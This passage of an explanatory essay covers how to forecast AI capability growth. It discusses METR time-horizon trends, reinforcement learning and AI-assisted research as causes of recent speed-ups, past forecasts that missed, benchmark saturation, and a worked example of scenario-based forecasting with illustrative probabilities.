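The agreement with the staff's figure is encouraging but not strong evidence, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's guess implies that AI makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, whereas *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI sped up engineering 1.6-fold but overall progress only about 1.15-fold. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also judged in 2026 that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. The rival explanation, that Anthropic began large-scale RL later than OpenAI, does not require such a speed-up.

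A single model can also make a trend appear to break. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, it compared the slope of its models' scores before and after a chosen earlier model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the results, gives the ratio of the two slopes as 1.86 if the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it comes at Opus 4.6. In the second case, the recent slope of 67 points a year rests almost entirely on one jump. Anthropic's statement on the next Opus model, quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, puts Claude Opus 4.7 only about one point above the old trend of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos, so its score doesn't undo the jump at the frontier, but it shows that the 67-point slope didn't predict the scores of Anthropic's other models.

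RL therefore explains most of the 2024 break, while the later break probably has several causes, with AI assistance growing in importance during 2026. The causes matter for forecasts because gains from newly scaled RL should fade as it takes up more of the training budget, while gains from AI-assisted research could grow with each better model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

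### How earlier forecasts turned out

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, once projected how often AI-written programs would pass their tests at different training budgets.

| Training budget | Projected pass rate |
|---|---|
| $10 million | about 65% |
| $100 million | about 75% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | about 90% |

Taken literally, CSET's figures imply that increasing spending a thousandfold from a billion dollars would only halve the failures. CSET noted that record pass rates already exceeded all these figures because users had found cleverer ways of applying existing models. It also saw initial signs that training compute was growing more slowly, whereas Epoch AI still estimates growth of about fivefold a year since 2020. CSET's arithmetic may have described one method fairly, but it failed as a forecast because the methods changed. Ord's conclusion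 that longer reasoning was the only route left failed for the same reason.

Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes having seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a measured time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps.

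The best-known trend in the field, METR's seven-month doubling of time horizons, then proved too slow. In January 2026 Cotra used it to forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The trend implied a little under 20 hours, which Cotra raised to 24 in case progress had sped up, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reported in March that METR had already measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after the previous leader.

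The same faster trend has made the dates in Whitfill and colleagues' paper obsolete. If the time horizon doubles every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it reaches a working month in mid-2027. Even if it doubles every 6.6 months, it gets there in early 2028, before the 2029 date the paper gives for no slowdown. The paper may still be right that slower growth in compute means slower progress, but its starting trend was out of date within months.

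The opposite error is to treat a one-off gain as a new permanent rate. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months, and a new training method multiplies it by a further four over one year. During that year, it seems to double every 3.2 months. If growth then returns to the earlier rate, someone who extends the faster pace for two more years will overestimate the time horizon by a factor of 16. A forecaster can guard against this by asking whether the method can be scaled up further without much more spending.

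Bounded tests make plateaus hard to interpret. CSET's pass rates could not exceed 100 per cent. Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but the tasks used to measure them do. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were hard enough for it. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called even the expanded task set nearly saturated, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A plateau on those tasks would therefore be weak evidence that the models had stopped improving. Fitting an S-curve cannot predict where a real plateau would come either, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential and tiny changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling.

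METR has since added much longer tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tests also required judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept to the exponential trend on some capabilities, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters should therefore not assume from coding tasks that models will improve as quickly at choosing research directions.

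### Writing the forecast down

A checkable forecast must specify the measure, the success rate, the kind of task and the starting point. "AI will do month-long projects by 2028" specifies none of these. A better forecast would be "By 2028, a public model will succeed half the time at well-specified software tasks that take an expert 167 hours, up from 16 hours today."

The forecaster can then list scenarios that differ in their causes and attach a probability to each. The probabilities below are purely illustrative.

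| Scenario | Doubling time | Months to reach 167 hours | Probability | Signs to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute slows, but AI assistance doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | 3.3 months | 11 | 15% | Models improve quickly at constant training compute, at several labs |
| Everything continues | 4.0 months | 14 | 25% | Leading labs' compute still grows about fourfold a year or more |
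| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 5.2 months | 18 | 30% | Labs' compute growth falls towards 2.5-fold, and efficiency still triples each year |
| Compute and algorithms both slow | 6.6 months | 22 | 15% | Yearly efficiency gains fall to about twofold as well |
| Compute slows and the extra gains from RL run out | 9.1 months | 31 | 15% | Large increases in RL bring little improvement in code and mathematics |

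On these numbers, the chance of reaching the milestone is 40 per cent within 14 months and 70 per cent within 18. The table leaves out the most extreme possibility, Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which AI keeps speeding up its own improvement. That extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, and a forecaster who takes it seriously needs a separate row for it. The starting point is also uncertain. If today's true horizon is 2.3 times shorter or longer than 16 hours, the date moves by about 5 months at a four-month doubling time and 11 months at a nine-month one.

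Watching the time horizon alone is a slow way to tell which scenario is happening. After six months it would have grown 2.8-fold if everything continues and 2.2-fold if only compute slows, and one noisy measurement could easily hide that difference. After two years the factors would be 64 and 25, but by then the forecast would be much less useful.

Chip purchases and labs' spending give earlier warning because they show up in company accounts months before the models trained on them appear. Financing for the purchases can also fail before spending falls. Chip rental prices are another sign, though a rise can be interpreted in more than one way. Todd expects them to rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported a rise of about 30 per cent that year and linked it to growing demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

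The most useful measurement would be a yearly test of current methods at a fixed amount of compute, since it would separate the gains from better algorithms from the gains from larger training runs. Labs could publish the result without revealing how the methods work. Until they do, a forecaster should revise the probabilities whenever a lab discloses a model's training compute. The forecaster should also expect the scenario in the row labelled "everything continues" to become less likely as the leading labs' share of the world's chips grows.
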